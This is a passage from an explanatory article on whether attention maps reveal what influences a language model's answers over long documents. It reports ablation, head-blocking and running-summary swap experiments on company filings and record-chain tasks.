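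Attention could also miss necessary information. In another task, one record pointed to a second, which pointed to a third that held the value. All four models solved this almost perfectly with the full list. When Allchin hid all but the three records with the most attention, accuracy ranged from 41% to 98%, depending on the model and on how he combined the heads. Keeping the three records in the chain instead gave 99% or more. In the worst case, attention from the answer missed the middle record because the model had already used it in an earlier layer. Tracing attention back through the layers, an approach similar to rollout, raised accuracy to between 90% and 99%.

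### A risk paragraph in a company filing

Liu and Liu studied how a passage influences a model's judgement when no passage contains the answer. For each of 12 US companies, they wrote one paragraph of bad news, such as a warning that the company was close to breaching a condition of a loan. They put each paragraph in a shortened version of that company's annual report and asked a model whether to buy, hold or sell. They measured the paragraph's influence as the probability of "sell" with the paragraph included, minus the average probability of "sell" when each of five neutral paragraphs replaced it.

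They then made the document longer by adding accounting and legal text that had nothing to do with the company. In separate runs, they asked the model directly for the facts in the paragraph. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a hybrid model:

| Length in tokens | Influence on "sell" | Companies for which the model stated the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 points | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | +0.5 points | 12 of 12 |
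| 32,000 | +0.1 points | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | +0.4 points | 12 of 12 |

Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs for each company to measure how much any inserted paragraph changes the decision. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the bad news had no more effect than the irrelevant paragraphs. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B also lost the effect in long documents, while in the larger Qwen3.5-27B it fell from 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens to 3.4 at 128,000.

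The loss seems to depend more on the total length than on the distance between the paragraph and the question. At 32,000 tokens and above, moving the paragraph to within 1,000 tokens of the question didn't restore its influence. At 128,000 tokens, repeating the paragraph word for word just before the question raised its influence to only 1.3 points. Asking the model for the facts first, then putting its answer before the question, raised it to 8.5 points.

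An attention map depends on the question in the same way. A map of the model's reply to "How close is the company to breaching its loan conditions?" might highlight the right paragraph however long the document is. That wouldn't show that the paragraph affects the model's advice on whether to sell.

### Blocking the heads that respond

Liu and Liu next looked for heads that responded to the bad news. They measured how much attention each head gave the bad-news paragraph from the last token before the decision, then subtracted what the head gave a neutral paragraph in the same place. The head with the largest difference was in layer 27. At 2,000 tokens, it gave the bad news 1.5% of its attention, about four times what it gave the neutral text. It gave the bad news more attention than the neutral text for 11 of the 12 companies. At 128,000 tokens, the bad news paragraph's share fell to 0.06%.

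A map from this head would look like a good explanation, since its attention follows the content and fades as the influence does. To test this, the researchers blocked access to the paragraph at 2,000 tokens. They measured the effect on a score of how strongly the model favoured selling, which the bad news raised by about 0.22:

| Attention blocked | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Selected heads, to the bad news | +0.040 |
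| Random heads, to the bad news | +0.029 |
| All heads, to the bad news | −0.092 |
| All heads, to the neutral paragraph | +0.007 |

Neither of the first two changes is clearly different from zero, so the decision didn't depend on the selected heads. Other heads, or the model's running summary, must have been able to supply the same information. In contrast, masking retrieval heads badly hurt performance when the task was to find a fact.

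Blocking every head reduced the influence by 44–48%, after subtracting the effect of the same block on the neutral paragraph. The exact figure depended on whether the block applied only to the decision's tokens or to all later tokens.

That estimate is less certain than it looks. In an earlier set of runs, blocking all heads from attending to the decision's tokens changed the score by only −0.054, with a margin of error that included zero. Liu and Liu also blocked attention to irrelevant text in the same document. For some companies this changed the score by several points, far more than the bad news itself did, and they report it as a failed control. Blocking attention can evidently disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to what the text says.

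### Swapping the running summary

As a hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base carries information forward both in its stored keys and values and in its running summary. Liu and Liu separated the two with a swap:

1. The model reads one document up to the end of the bad news, and a second document up to the end of the neutral paragraph. The documents are otherwise identical.
2. The researchers copy the running summary from one run into the other and leave the stored keys and values alone.
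3. The model reads the rest of the document and makes its decision.

The researchers swapped summaries in both directions, at 2,000 tokens. As a check, they also swapped summaries between two neutral documents, which had no bad news to transfer.

| Swap | Size of the effect | Share of the paragraph's influence |
|---|---|---|
| None (full influence of the bad news) | 0.191 | 100% |
| Neutral summary into the document with bad news | 0.124 removed | 65% |
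| Bad-news summary into the neutral document | 0.085 created | 44% |
| Between two neutral documents | 0.046 in either direction | 24% |

In the third row, the text being read did not contain the bad news, yet 44% of the news's influence still appeared. The last row shows that the swap itself causes some disturbance, but this had no consistent direction and averaged only +0.008, while both real swaps had the expected effect in 10 of the 12 companies.

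The percentages aren't shares of a whole, so adding them to the result for blocked attention can give more than 100%. The two routes affect each other, because each layer works on vectors that earlier layers of both kinds have changed.

For a hybrid model, an attention map can therefore leave out much of what influenced the answer. In the third row, no head could attend to the bad news because none of its tokens were there, so even a perfect map of every head would have missed it. In an ordinary document, a clause that looks pale on the map may still have affected the answer through the running summary.

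The map may also show influence in the wrong place. Later tokens can pick up information about the clause from the summary, and the answer would then attend to those tokens. Tracing weights back through the layers could in principle lead to the clause in a model that uses only attention, but in a hybrid model the tracing would fail wherever information had passed through the summary.

Blocking attention also doesn't fully remove the clause in these models, because it remains in the running summary. To measure the clause's full influence, researchers have to replace the text before the model reads it.

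In this experiment, attention's estimated effect was about as large as the summary's. The swaps used one model and short documents, so they can't show whether the summary or attention causes the loss of influence at 128,000 tokens. Their relative effects may also differ in hybrid models with more attention layers.

### Unusual inputs

The most common objection to ablation is that it produces inputs unlike the model's training data, so the answer may change only because the input is unusual. Sun and colleagues give this as a reason for using cases with known sources. The random ablations behind AT2 are an extreme example because they remove half of the tokens, often from the middle of a sentence. Blocking attention from answer options to a passage, which hurt one Qwen model's performance far more than moving the passage did, may be another example.

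Allchin tested whether the method of removal mattered. Blocking attention to a record and overwriting it with filler led to the same conclusion in all 200 examples. This is reassuring, but the two methods may not agree as well on documents such as contracts. His models had seen the same kind of filler throughout their training, and each record was complete in itself, while a paragraph of a contract depends more on its surroundings.

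With real documents, researchers can check whether the edit itself has an effect by making the same kind of edit to an irrelevant passage. Liu and Liu did this in a further test with 20 complete company filings, where they replaced a real disclosure with neutral text. Replacing an unrelated passage with the same neutral text changed the probability of "sell" by only 0.1 points, so the edit itself had little effect in this test.

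### Repeated facts

If a document states a fact twice, like the earlier bug report that names the error twice, removing either copy may not change the model's answer, even though an attention map might correctly highlight both. When Allchin put several copies of the needed record in the list, hiding any one of them no longer changed the answer.

One remedy is to remove all the copies together. In the test with 20 real filings, Liu and Liu searched for other passages that repeated the disclosure's figures and deleted about 100 sentences from every version. After that, removing the disclosure from an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens lowered Qwen3.5-27B's probability of "sell" by an average of 3.7 points, although the margin of error narrowly included zero. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the effect was 4.2 points and statistically significant. In the complete filings, the effect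 was zero, though the model could state the disclosed facts in all 20.

To address this, Allchin hid everything except one record and checked whether the model could still answer. When a document contains several copies of the record, the model can answer from any of them, so the test identifies every passage that would have been enough on its own. It can't show which copy the model used when it had them all.

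This test also has a weakness, because in the task with a chain of three records, the model often copied the only value still visible, even without the records that led to it. Similarly, if a contract's only remaining clause says that invoices are due in sixty days, a model may answer "sixty days" to a question about termination.

### Answers the model already knows

A model can also give the same answer after ablation because it knew or guessed the answer, as Arbel and Hoffman's models often did with hidden clauses. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the clause when it is there.

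Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by first asking the model each question without a passage, then keeping only the passages that contradicted its answer. Their results therefore don't cover passages that agree with the answer the model would give without them, as standard contract terms usually do.

Liu and Liu chose real filings published after the models' training had ended, removed each disclosure, and asked the models about it. The models still answered correctly for three companies, either because some trace of the fact remained in the filing or because they had learned it elsewhere. For those companies, the measured influence of the removed text is probably too low.

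For a single contract, a researcher can change the fact instead of removing it, by replacing "sixty" with "forty-seven" in clause 14.2 and in any copies, and then ask the question again. If the model now answers "forty-seven days", it took the number from the edited text, even if it could have guessed "sixty" without reading the contract.
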